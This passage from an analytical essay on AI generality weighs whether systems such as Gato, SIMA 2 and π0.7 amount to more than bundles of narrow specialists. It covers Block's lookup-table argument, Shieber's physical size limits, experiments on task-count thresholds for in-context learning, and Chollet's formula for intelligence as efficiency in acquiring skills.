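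| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 1 | 68.0 |
| DeepMind Control Suite, using physical measurements | 30 | 63.6 |
| Procgen (simple games with changing levels) | 16 | 60.8 |
| Atari | 51 | 30.9 |
| DeepMind Control Suite, using images | 28 | 26.3 |

The paper gives averages for twelve groups containing 542 tasks in total. Gato's overall average is about 76 if every task counts equally, but about 65 if every group does, because the large DeepMind Lab group no longer dominates.

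Gato reached the average human score or better in 23 of the 51 Atari games. A network of the same size and design trained only on Atari did so in 44, so at this size learning the other tasks seems to have made Gato worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might do better. They also describe its conversational replies as often superficial or factually wrong.

### What Gato transferred

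High scores on the training tasks don't show whether learning one task helped with another. To test that, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data. They had hoped Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, but it could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, which sometimes covered just a few moments of play. They therefore fine-tuned it, training it further on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations.

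They did the same with networks that had trained only on tasks from the same group, only on text and images, or not at all. All the networks in this comparison had 364 million parameters.

| Held-out task | Training that helped most | Effect of training only on text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All the data, then the same group alone | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | All the data, by a smaller margin | Worse than no earlier training |
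| Collecting apples in order in DeepMind Lab | The same group alone came close to the maximum reward of 19, and other data added nothing visible | Some benefit |
| Atari boxing | No earlier training at all | No benefit |

The largest gain was on a real robot arm. Gato had trained on recordings of an arm stacking a red block on a blue one, and the new task was to stack blue on green. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to collect, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts.

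This is clear evidence of transfer, but the old and new tasks were very similar. In a related experiment with a simulated arm, a network trained only on block stacking did best overall, so Gato's hundreds of other tasks seem to have helped little or not at all.

### The storage-bucket objection

Some machine-learning researchers thought that Gato did no more than a storage bucket of specialist models with a short script for choosing which one to run. In the control tests, Gato's developers gave it the opening of a successful demonstration to indicate which task to do. On this view, choosing the demonstration is much like choosing a file from the bucket. Someone who wanted a new skill could also fine-tune the closest specialist, without training Gato first.

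*Gato's Generalisation*, an essay that plays devil's advocate, likewise concludes that Gato is no more general than the experts it learned from. It points out that fine-tuning was fast after training on closely related tasks, and that training on unrelated tasks could make it worse. It also speculates that the network learned to recognise each task from cues in the input and then handled the tasks more or less separately. If so, Gato would be a collection of separate skills within a single network. Reed and colleagues found that the network's internal activity clustered by task, which fits this guess, but a network that shared skills between similar tasks could also produce clusters.

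The objection is slightly overstated. On the pole and assembly tasks, training on everything worked better than training on the same group alone, so data from other groups must have helped. But those are only two of the four tasks, and Reed and colleagues did not try fine-tuning the nearest specialist on any of them, which is the comparison needed to test the objection.

One reply is that people wrote the text and captions in Gato's training data, so there was no expert model to put in the bucket. The BabyAI recordings came from a program that could see extra information about each level, and Gato learned to do nearly as well without that information. In principle, a network can also learn from human demonstrators or from models that have since been deleted. This is a real advantage over a bucket of models, but a limited one for Gato, because most of its control data came from models that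 DeepMind could have kept.

Another reply is that transfer might appear with scale. Reed and colleagues compared networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. The larger ones did better on the training tasks and generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to new stacking problems. Critics answered that a larger network might do better still if it trained only on related tasks. Nobody could settle this in 2022 because it depended on systems that did not exist yet.

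### The selector problem

A selector's job is easy when the tasks are known in advance, but much harder in a situation nobody prepared for. Suppose a shop's freezer breaks down on a public holiday, and the owner has a bundle with separate programs for food safety, finding repair firms, insurance claims and writing notices. All of them could help, but none was built to deal with a broken freezer. The selector has to work out which questions need answers, decide which is most urgent, pass information from one program to another and detect answers that make no sense. A designer could not write a rule for every case, since 100 programs allow 10 billion sequences of five steps.

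This is a serious problem for the bundle argument. If the selector can only match requests to known tasks, the bundle will fail in unfamiliar environments and so won't meet a criterion that includes them. If the selector can deal with the freezer, it has much of what people usually mean by general intelligence, and it is no longer clear that the bundle is narrow. The same question arises for larger collections, such as the AI services Eric Drexler describes.

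A defender of the argument could reply that choosing an expert takes less ability than being one. A hospital receptionist can send patients to the right department without being able to treat them. The small selector in *ToolOrchestra* got good results by managing other models, which supports this reply.

But a small selector can still be the most important part of a system. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested teams of language models on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Well-organised teams of small models could match or beat a larger model working alone, and the results depended mainly on the capacity of the coordinating model, not on the size of the others. All the models were from the Qwen family, so the pattern may not hold for other families.

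*Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) found something similar with robots. GPT-6 Astra built up a library of robot skills, and other language models then used the same library. One of them, Sol, did about as well as Astra, but results varied widely between models, and MiniMax often used up its allotted requests before finishing.

Adding more solvers doesn't necessarily help either. *OrchSLM* (2026) studied when adding another model to a group of small language models makes it harder to choose between them. It found that good routing depends on the task, each model's strengths, which other models are in the group and how much the models agree.

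The selectors in these studies are all broadly trained language models. The studies show that a bundle can do well with a capable selector, but not that a bundle with a narrow selector can do well in unfamiliar situations.

### Transfer to new games

Agents released since 2025 give better evidence of whether one network can do more than a collection of specialists. The result depends on what the testers keep out of training. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes new levels of a familiar game, which keep the same rules, from new games, which may have different rules, graphics and controls.

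*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini language model trained further in ten virtual worlds, seven of them commercial games. DeepMind tested it on two games outside this training, Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks in only two (collecting dirt and fighting a spider).

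Many of these tasks are hard for beginners. On their first attempts, people who had never played the games succeeded about 19% of the time on a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% in ASKA. The SIMA team warns against comparing people and agents too closely, because people often failed by running out of time, while the agents failed by exploring badly.

Neither Gemini nor game training alone would have been enough. Without game training, two versions of Gemini succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the games that SIMA 2 trained on. SIMA 1 had game training but not Gemini's general knowledge, and it did poorly in new games. A system that could only switch between Gemini and SIMA 1 could not do what SIMA 2 did. This seems to be the kind of benefit from combining skills that Gato's critics had looked for and not found.

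Minecraft, however, is one of the most written-about games in the world, so Gemini already had a lot of information about it. Game training also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to Gemini's, by about 15% on a mathematics benchmark and 20% on a science benchmark.

Results on "held-out" games can also overstate how well an agent handles unfamiliar ones. According to the survey, the developers of the original SIMA held some games out when training it to act, but had already used images from some of those games to train its vision components. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports near-human or better results on most of a set of unfamiliar browser games, but it counts the agent's best result from at least five runs. An agent that reaches a given score in 30% of its runs has an 83% chance of reaching it at least once in five runs.

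Even small changes to a task can slow an agent's learning. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had agents play a game repeatedly, either in a fixed version or in one whose visible details changed each time while the rules stayed the same. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini Flash models improved much more slowly when the details changed, while Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were affected less. Some agents remembered what had worked without remembering why it worked.

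### Transfer to new rooms and robot bodies

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has run an experiment much like Gato's. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained a single model with about 5 billion parameters on data that included recordings of specialists. Unlike Gato, the model generally matched the specialists. It made espresso about as well as they did and processed more laundry and cardboard boxes per hour.

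The model also folded shirts on a large two-armed robot for which it had no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time. The people who recorded the original folding data, on a smaller robot, had often tilted the gripper. On the larger robot, the model gripped the cloth vertically, which suited that robot's arms better. A collection of separate narrow programs would have had no folding program for this robot, and the one for the smaller robot would have used the wrong grip. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot training data hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

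On longer tasks, the model again needed a selector to choose and order its skills. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only a single instruction, but it could do the steps if a person talked it through them. Ai and colleagues then used these instructions to train another model to take the person's place, and that model did about as well as the person.

Robots also handle unfamiliar rooms better than they used to. π0.7 followed instructions much better than earlier models in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoid robots made by Figure completed 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a version without Figure's data on human behaviour.

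Several studies compare how models perform on familiar and new robots or tasks. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) trained a model on one robot arm and tested it on another. The model describes actions by where the gripper should go rather than by joint angles, so the same instruction applies to both arms.

| System | Success in familiar conditions | Success in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 (Ai and colleagues) | Often above 90% | 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot |
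| GPT-6 Astra with its skill library (*Alignment Drives Reuse*) | 88.5% | 74.0% on a new robot |
| *VLMs are Native Action Models* | 63.9% | 62.2% on a new arm |

The drop is modest in each case, but the tests differ too much to rank the systems. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't always tell whether a task is new to π0.7, because its training data contain so many scenes and behaviours.

Learning can transfer between tasks as well. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) trained a model on three sets of simulated tasks and tested it on a fourth, where its success rate rose from 0.4% to 39.0%. With a different simulator and robot, the success rate rose from 10.7% to 39.9% for picking up objects but only from 13.0% to 17.0% for lining up blocks.

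General ability in other fields is not yet enough to control any robot well. *OmniAct* (2026) tested a specialised robot model on simulated robots it had never controlled, and the model succeeded 63.0% of the time. On the types of task that it and GPT-6 Astra both attempted, the specialised model scored 64.7% and Astra scored 41.1% with the same number of steps. Astra kept trying different solutions, but it was still 9.9 percentage points behind when it had twice as many steps.

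Some robots can now learn from a demonstration without fine-tuning, as Reed and colleagues had hoped Gato would. Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reports that GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist, can attempt a task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Researchers also taught it to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, and when they replaced the brush with a banana, it swept up the blocks with the banana. Generalist itself compares the short demonstrations to reminding the model of something it can almost do already.

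People still have to adapt the model for many uses. *LAP* (2026) notes that a new robot often needs extensive adaptation, although its own method aims to avoid this. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets customers upload their own data and fine-tune the company's models for each application. If a narrow system is one that people must rework when the task changes, robots that need this service are still partly narrow.

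## How far a collection of narrow skills can stretch

A bundle of narrow solvers fails on any task that none of them covers, and people then have to adapt it. In principle, though, its makers could prepare for every situation in advance. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine built this way in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

### Block's table of conversations

Block's target was an idea based on the Turing test, in which a judge types questions and tries to tell a machine from a person. According to this idea, a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type. His machine would work as follows:

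1. Programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite.
2. They keep only the strings that read as conversations in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. It does the same after each new sentence from the judge.

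Block writes that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He thinks a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, not just its makers'.

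He also extends the idea from conversation to action. A robot's cameras and other sensors could send only a finite number of different signals in a lifetime, so programmers could list a suitable action for every possible history of signals. The robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation. It would be the extreme case of a bundle, with a separate entry for each situation and a selector that only finds the matching entry.

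Block's lookup table would even pass tests of learning, because its replies depend on the whole conversation so far. A judge could invent a card game, explain the rules and start to play, and the table would already contain sensible moves. It could also contain beginner's mistakes that become rarer with practice. Replacing "can solve many problems" with "can learn to solve new ones" doesn't rule out his counterexample if the test measures only behaviour.

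Some philosophers reject Block's conclusion about inner workings. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a better behavioural criterion might exclude the lookup table.

### The size of the table

English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, because the preceding letters usually make the next one easy to guess. There are therefore about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible conversations of 1,000 characters (about 200 words, or a minute of speech), far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

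A smaller table would store only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, this table needs about 2⁵⁰⁰ entries, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. This estimate is too low in one respect, because the judge can also type improbable sentences or gibberish, which need replies too.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated the longest conversation that a physically possible lookup table could support. If each smallest meaningful volume of space held one bit, the universe could store fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits, enough for a table covering conversations of about 670 characters. A stricter limit from research on quantum gravity, about 10¹²⁰ bits, reduces this to about 400 characters. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would cover only about 4,000 characters, or less than five minutes of speech.

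More storage hardly helps, because each extra character doubles the size of the table. In a supplement to his later paper, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated these limits:

| Size and density of the store | Longest conversation it could cover |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, at the greatest density | 37 seconds |
| Only as far across as signals could travel in time, at the greatest density | 27 seconds |
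| One mile in radius, at the greatest density | 23 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

However, a judge can try only a few conversations, and a small table might happen to contain them. Shieber's answer is to choose the conversations at random. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would reply sensibly in more than 75% of k randomly chosen ones would be less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A judge who sees a machine do this well can therefore be almost certain that it can handle a large share of the conversations she never tried, more than any table could store.

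This argument holds only if the machine's makers could not predict the questions. Shieber likens a test limited to prepared topics to a "cooked demo", which may convince an onlooker but gives no evidence of general ability. Public benchmarks have the same weakness, since a table of answers to 10,000 published questions would fit on a phone.

### What the size limit rules out

Shieber accepts Block's point that a lookup table could in principle pass a Turing test, so passing does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that passing makes intelligence overwhelmingly probable, which is as good as a guarantee in practice. In 2014 he concluded that such a memorising machine is not a valid objection to the test.

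Block had already considered the objection that such a table would be too large. He roughly estimated that an hour of conversation would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He replied that the table only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He also pointed out that anyone who adds "without an enormous table" to the definition is no longer judging by behaviour alone, because the new condition is about how the machine works.

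Both replies are reasonable, but they concern different claims. The table is a counterexample to breadth as a definition of generality, if Block is right that the table isn't general. It doesn't weaken breadth as evidence of generality, because no assessor will ever encounter a table the size of the universe.

Scott Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the table would be finite even if a conversation could contain 10²⁰ bits, so a computer program that passes the Turing test exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who thinks computers could never pass therefore has to argue that the program would need too much time, memory or code.

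Aaronson also describes an argument that earlier writers used against John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a program that converses without understanding. A compact program cannot store every reply, so they argued that we can explain how it converses only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. The argument would mean that two machines with identical behaviour could differ in whether they have a mind because one is much larger.

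*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) dismisses the table more quickly, arguing that code that mostly computes, rather than solves, is irrelevant to the philosophy of mind. But a judge could not tell computing from solving by behavior alone, and Block invented the machine to make that point.

The argument from size shows that current language models can't be looking up whole conversations. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, only enough to store a single bit about each plausible text of 44 characters. Current models reply sensibly to far longer prompts, so they must be using some structure in language and in the problems people ask about to produce many more replies than they could store.

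A compact program that exploits the structure of a problem can still be narrow. A few lines of code can add any two 20-digit numbers, although there are about 10⁴⁰ such pairs. A chess engine also handles far more positions than it could store.

The size of Block's table is a poor objection to bundles of compact programs, because whether such a bundle is practical depends on how many programs it needs. If all the tasks people care about fell into 10,000 families, with one good program for each, a bundle could cover them all and be no larger than many existing software projects. But if tasks combine in new ways that each need a separate program, the number of programs would grow much as the number of entries in the table does. A builder could avoid that growth only with solvers that work together or a method that covers many combinations.

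### Levels of a video game

A network that does well on many tasks might have a separate skill for each one, or a single method that works for all of them. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers studied this by controlling exactly how many tasks a network trained on.

An early example is CoinRun, a simple game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. A program can generate unlimited levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth had an unlimited supply and played about 2 million. The researchers trained all nine for 256 million steps, then tested them on new levels without further training.

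An agent that had learned to play CoinRun, rather than memorised its levels, should do about as well on new levels as on old ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent trained on unlimited levels did best on new ones. At the time, researchers usually tested game-playing agents on their training levels, so they would not have seen this gap.

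In a harder version with several coins, training on more levels eventually improved the agents' scores even on the levels they had practised. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger training set gives an agent more chances to learn skills useful across levels. A lookup table would not improve this way, because adding an entry for one level doesn't help with another.

Procgen, the follow-up benchmark in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), has 16 games with randomly generated levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard procedure as training a separate agent for each game on 200 easy levels or 500 hard ones. Leading methods of the time did significantly worse on new levels than on training levels in every game. Even if they had closed this gap, the result would have been a collection of 16 agents that could each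 play only one game.

### Learning to classify scrambled images

Other experiments tested in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixels of every image with the same random formula and shuffled the labels, so all the 3s might be labeled 7. The model was given up to 99 scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one.

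Knowing what a 3 looks like is no help with a new scramble. The model has to work out from the examples which images belong together. To find out whether it was doing so, the researchers compared the accuracy of its first and last predictions on three kinds of task:

| Behaviour | Training tasks | New scrambles of the digits | Scrambles of other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Does well from the first image and doesn't improve | No improvement | No improvement |
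| Recognising a familiar task | Improves with more examples | No improvement | No improvement |
| Learning | Improves | Improves | Improves |

As the number of training tasks rose, the model went through these behaviours in order. Kirsch and colleagues needed at least 8,192 tasks to reach the learning stage, and their largest runs used about 34 million. The change was abrupt. At around 6,000 tasks, some runs ended up memorising and others learning, with almost none in between.

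They also trained a simpler network that saw only one image at a time, so it could not learn from examples in a prompt. The number of tasks it could do grew in proportion to its size, but it could not do any new tasks. It behaved much like a bundle of narrow skills, which needs more storage for each task added.

The learning model could also handle pictures that were not digits. The table below shows its accuracy after training only on scrambled digits and then seeing 99 examples of the new task. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on the new examples by gradient descent, the standard method. Each set has ten categories, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

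| Pictures | Model trained on many scrambles | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The results for clothing and Japanese characters are good evidence that the model had learned a method and not just facts about digits. But on photographs the model did only a little better than guessing. Accuracy on the animals and vehicles rose to about 45% when the researchers first ran the pictures through a network already trained on photographs. The general method seems to have needed specialised knowledge to be useful on harder images.

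With a fixed amount of training, a model given too many tasks could get stuck and learn almost nothing. Using the same shuffled labels for part of each batch solved this. The model memorised those labels first, which helped it go on to learn the general method.

### Learning to fit a line

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a simpler task for which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers, w. In every example, the model sees eight inputs, x, and a target, y:

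y = w·x + noise

The term w·x is the sum of each input multiplied by its matching hidden number. The model has to predict each target from the examples before it, and a prompt contains up to 16 examples. The researchers varied M, the number of hidden lists in training, up to about a million (2²⁰) while keeping the total number of training examples the same.

They compared the model's predictions with those of two formulas. The memorising formula assumes that the hidden list is one of the M lists from training:

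ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ ÷ 2σ²)

Here ŵ is the estimate of the hidden list, wᵢ is the i-th training list, Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Training lists that fit the examples better get more weight, and no other formula can do better on the training tasks.

Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, allows for any list of numbers:

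ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

In this formula, X contains all the inputs so far, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. This is the best possible formula for new tasks because the researchers drew all the hidden numbers from a normal distribution.

Suppose each task has only one hidden number and the training tasks had 1 and 3. Given more and more examples from a new task whose hidden number is 2.4, the memorising formula will settle on 3, the nearest number it has stored, while ridge regression will approach 2.4.

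With up to about 64 training tasks, the model's predictions closely matched the memorising formula, and it did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues trained the model on more examples of the same tasks and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, the extra training brought the predictions closer to the memorising formula. Above it, they moved closer to ridge regression, even though the model still saw only a limited set of tasks.

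The model learned a general method even though training rewarded memorising. The researchers tested whether it was still memorising but could no longer store so many lists exactly. They blurred the memorising formula's stored lists by whatever amount worked best on new tasks, and the model still did better than the blurred formula. Training rewarded memorising because the original formula would have done slightly better than the model on the training tasks.

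The threshold rose slowly as the tasks became more complicated, from roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 hidden numbers to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. The storage a memoriser needs grows much faster. If ten values of each hidden number were enough for a rough answer, it would have to store 10⁸ lists for 8 hidden numbers and 10³² for 32. The argument from size applies here too, and in this experiment the researchers could see a network switch to the method that needs less storage.

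Smaller networks switched earlier. One with half as many layers had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, possibly because it had less capacity to memorise. A training technique that penalises large parameters also lowered the threshold, but it reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Later work on the threshold

In 2025, Yue Lu and colleagues published a mathematical analysis of a simplified transformer that found a similar transition from memorising to learning. This makes it less likely that the threshold was an accident of how Raventós and colleagues trained their networks. The analysis also suggests that the threshold depends on more than the number of tasks.

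Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues explain the transition as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising fits the training tasks slightly better than a general method does, but it becomes more complicated with every added task, while the general method does not. On this account, a network uses the general method when there are so many tasks that memorising them would be too complicated. It may go back to memorising if training continues for long enough, and this takes much longer when there are more tasks. In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, the threshold stayed the same after four times as much training, but a longer run might have moved it.

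Chase Goddard and colleagues varied how different the training tasks were. They trained a model on linear tasks from one region of the space of possible tasks, then tested it on the rest. When the region was small, the model could learn new tasks only inside it. When the region was large enough, the model could learn tasks from anywhere in the space, including parts it had never trained on. A developer therefore can't make a system general just by adding thousands of very similar tasks.

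The same threshold is hard to check for in large language models because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody has a clear way to count the tasks in a large body of text. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) adds that researchers often can't measure how much the training and test data overlap. It proposes training on several smaller collections from separate fields, which gives researchers more control over what is new to the model.

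### New tasks from the same family

The thresholds depend on what each experiment counted as a task, and most of the new tasks were closely related to the old ones:

| Experiment | Number of training tasks | When the behaviour changed | Source of the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | 100 to 16,000 levels, or unlimited | Gradually, with heavy memorising below 4,000 | The same level generator |
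| Kirsch and colleagues | Up to about 34 million scrambles | At about 8,000 | New scrambles of the same digits, or of other pictures |
| Raventós and colleagues | Up to about 1 million hidden lists | Between about 16,000 and 33,000 | The same distribution of hidden lists |

The model in the regression experiment learned to do any task in an infinite family, including tasks nobody had listed. It did this by learning ridge regression, a method that statisticians have used since 1970 and that fits in one line of code. Nobody would call that line a general intelligence, and an engineer could easily add it to a collection of narrow skills.

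A small change to the task shows how limited ridge regression is. Suppose there is one input, as likely to be negative as positive, and the target is its square. The best straight line through zero is then flat, so as the number of examples grows, ridge regression approaches a prediction of 0 for every input, although the correct answer for an input of 3 is 9. A model that had learned to imitate ridge regression would make the same mistake.

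The experiments therefore show that training on more tasks can turn memorised skills into a method for a whole family of tasks, but not that the method works outside that family. Kirsch and colleagues came closest to showing this when they trained a model on images of digits and tested it on images of clothing, but the model could still only sort fixed-size inputs into categories. A defender of the bundle argument can accept all these results and describe the bundle as a collection of methods, one for each family.

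A critic can reply that if training on thousands of related tasks produces a method for the whole family, training on enough different families might produce a method for learning new families. Gato's training covered only 604 control tasks, many nearly identical, so its limited transfer is weak evidence against this. Today's language models train on text about almost every subject, which could include enough families of tasks.

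This is plausible, but the thresholds from these experiments don't show how many families would be enough. Two levels of CoinRun differ far less than chess and tax law do, yet each pair counts as two tasks. What counts as a family also depends on how broadly the subject is defined. Ridge regression and a method for fitting curves belong to the same family if the subject is predicting numbers, but not if it is straight lines. If a family is broad enough to include most of what people do, a system that can handle only that family would still be far more general than any existing bundle of narrow skills.

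## Coping with tasks nobody prepared for

The most common fix for the breadth criterion is to require that a system also solve new problems, which a bundle is poorly equipped to handle. A system then counts as general if it can solve complex problems in many environments, including problems that neither it nor its makers have met before.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with animals in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a beaver can't learn to build a hive by watching bees, whereas a person can learn to build both by watching. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought the AI programs of the time were like the bee and the beaver, since Deep Blue could play chess but not draughts.

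An animal with both sets of instincts would have more skills than a bee, but it still could not learn to build a bridge. Adding more instincts would not make it like a person, because people differ from bees in how they get their skills as well as in how many they have.

The example simplifies the biology, because even bees can cope with a little novelty. In 2017, Olli Loukola and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn to roll a ball to a target for sugar water by watching another bee do it, a skill that wild bees have no use for.

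ARC Prize is a foundation that François Chollet co-founded to run tests of general intelligence. Its definition of AGI in *ARC-AGI Series* requires a system to adapt to problems that the system has not seen before and that its creators did not anticipate.

Block's table of conversations fails this requirement because its programmers anticipated everything a judge could type. But the requirement seems to make generality depend on a machine's history. Suppose two companies build identical machines, and only one company foresaw the tasks in the test. That company's machine would not count as general, while the other's might, even though both would behave identically.

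### How developers buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, worked out this approach in the most detail. He argues that high skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they want by writing their own knowledge into the program, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by collecting more training data. Chollet imagines a table that stores situations from a video game with a good action for each, and responds to any new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough recorded play, such a table could do well at any video game, but more data would not make it better at handling situations unlike those in the table.

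OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Developers can prepare for intelligence tests made for people, just as they can for a public benchmark. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that could solve the kind of geometric puzzles found in such tests. In Chollet's view, Evans had solved the puzzles and the program only carried out his solution.

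This also explains why chess misled so many experts. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a broader ability to learn. A chess program may owe its skill entirely to the general intelligence of its engineers. Chollet would likewise say that the intelligence behind a bundle belongs to the people who wrote its solvers. People arguably owe their abilities to evolution and their teachers, but they keep learning new skills after their teachers have left, while a bundle gains new skills only when its engineers add them.

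### New to the system or new to its makers

A task can be new to a program but familiar to the person who wrote it. Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 tax returns and writes fixed rules for finding mistakes in them. The program has never processed these returns, but a good score on them would prove little, because the engineer chose the rules to fit them. A fair test needs returns that the engineer hasn't seen either. Chollet calls success in situations new to the system "system-centric" generalisation, and success in those new to both the system and its developer "developer-aware" generalisation.

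He also distinguishes degrees of generalisation:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Situations with no uncertainty | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a range of related tasks | A robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee |
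| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | People |

Chollet uses "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks that people can experience. In 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached even broad generalisation. He classed CoinRun as local generalisation, because its new game levels come from the same generator as the old ones. A bundle of trained solvers could generalise locally in each of its tasks without generalising broadly.

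### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each task contributes the following amount to a system's score:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The score is the average contribution over all the tasks in a range that the assessor chooses. The terms are as follows:

- Value is how much the assessor cares about the task.
- Skill is the level of performance that the system has to reach.
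- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts to practise. The "solution" is the shortest program that does the task well enough.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while practising, divided by the length of the solution. It can be greater than 1, because a slow learner may need the same information several times.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing if one combines the system's starting knowledge with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. That program may leave out details that matter later, such as what to do in a situation that never came up.

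If a system reaches the required skill only after some courses of practice, the formula also multiplies by the probability of those courses.

Suppose four systems learn a new card game, with value and skill both set to 1. The shortest program that plays the game well is 1,000 bits long. The first system starts with 200 of those bits, so its priors are 0.2, and it learns the other 800 through practice, so its experience is 0.8. The shortest program that plays all the practice hands perfectly lacks 500 of the 1,000 bits, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.5.

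| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| System with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bundle with a finished program for the game | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four end up playing the game equally well, but the bundle scores 0 on Chollet's formula because it had nothing to learn. It also scores 0 on any task it has no program for, since it never reaches the required skill. The formula therefore separates a bundle from a learner much more clearly than Goertzel's measure of breadth, which put a large bundle only about half a bit lower.

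The formula also avoids the problem of the two identical machines. It depends on what a system contains at the start and not on what its makers foresaw, so both machines get the same score.

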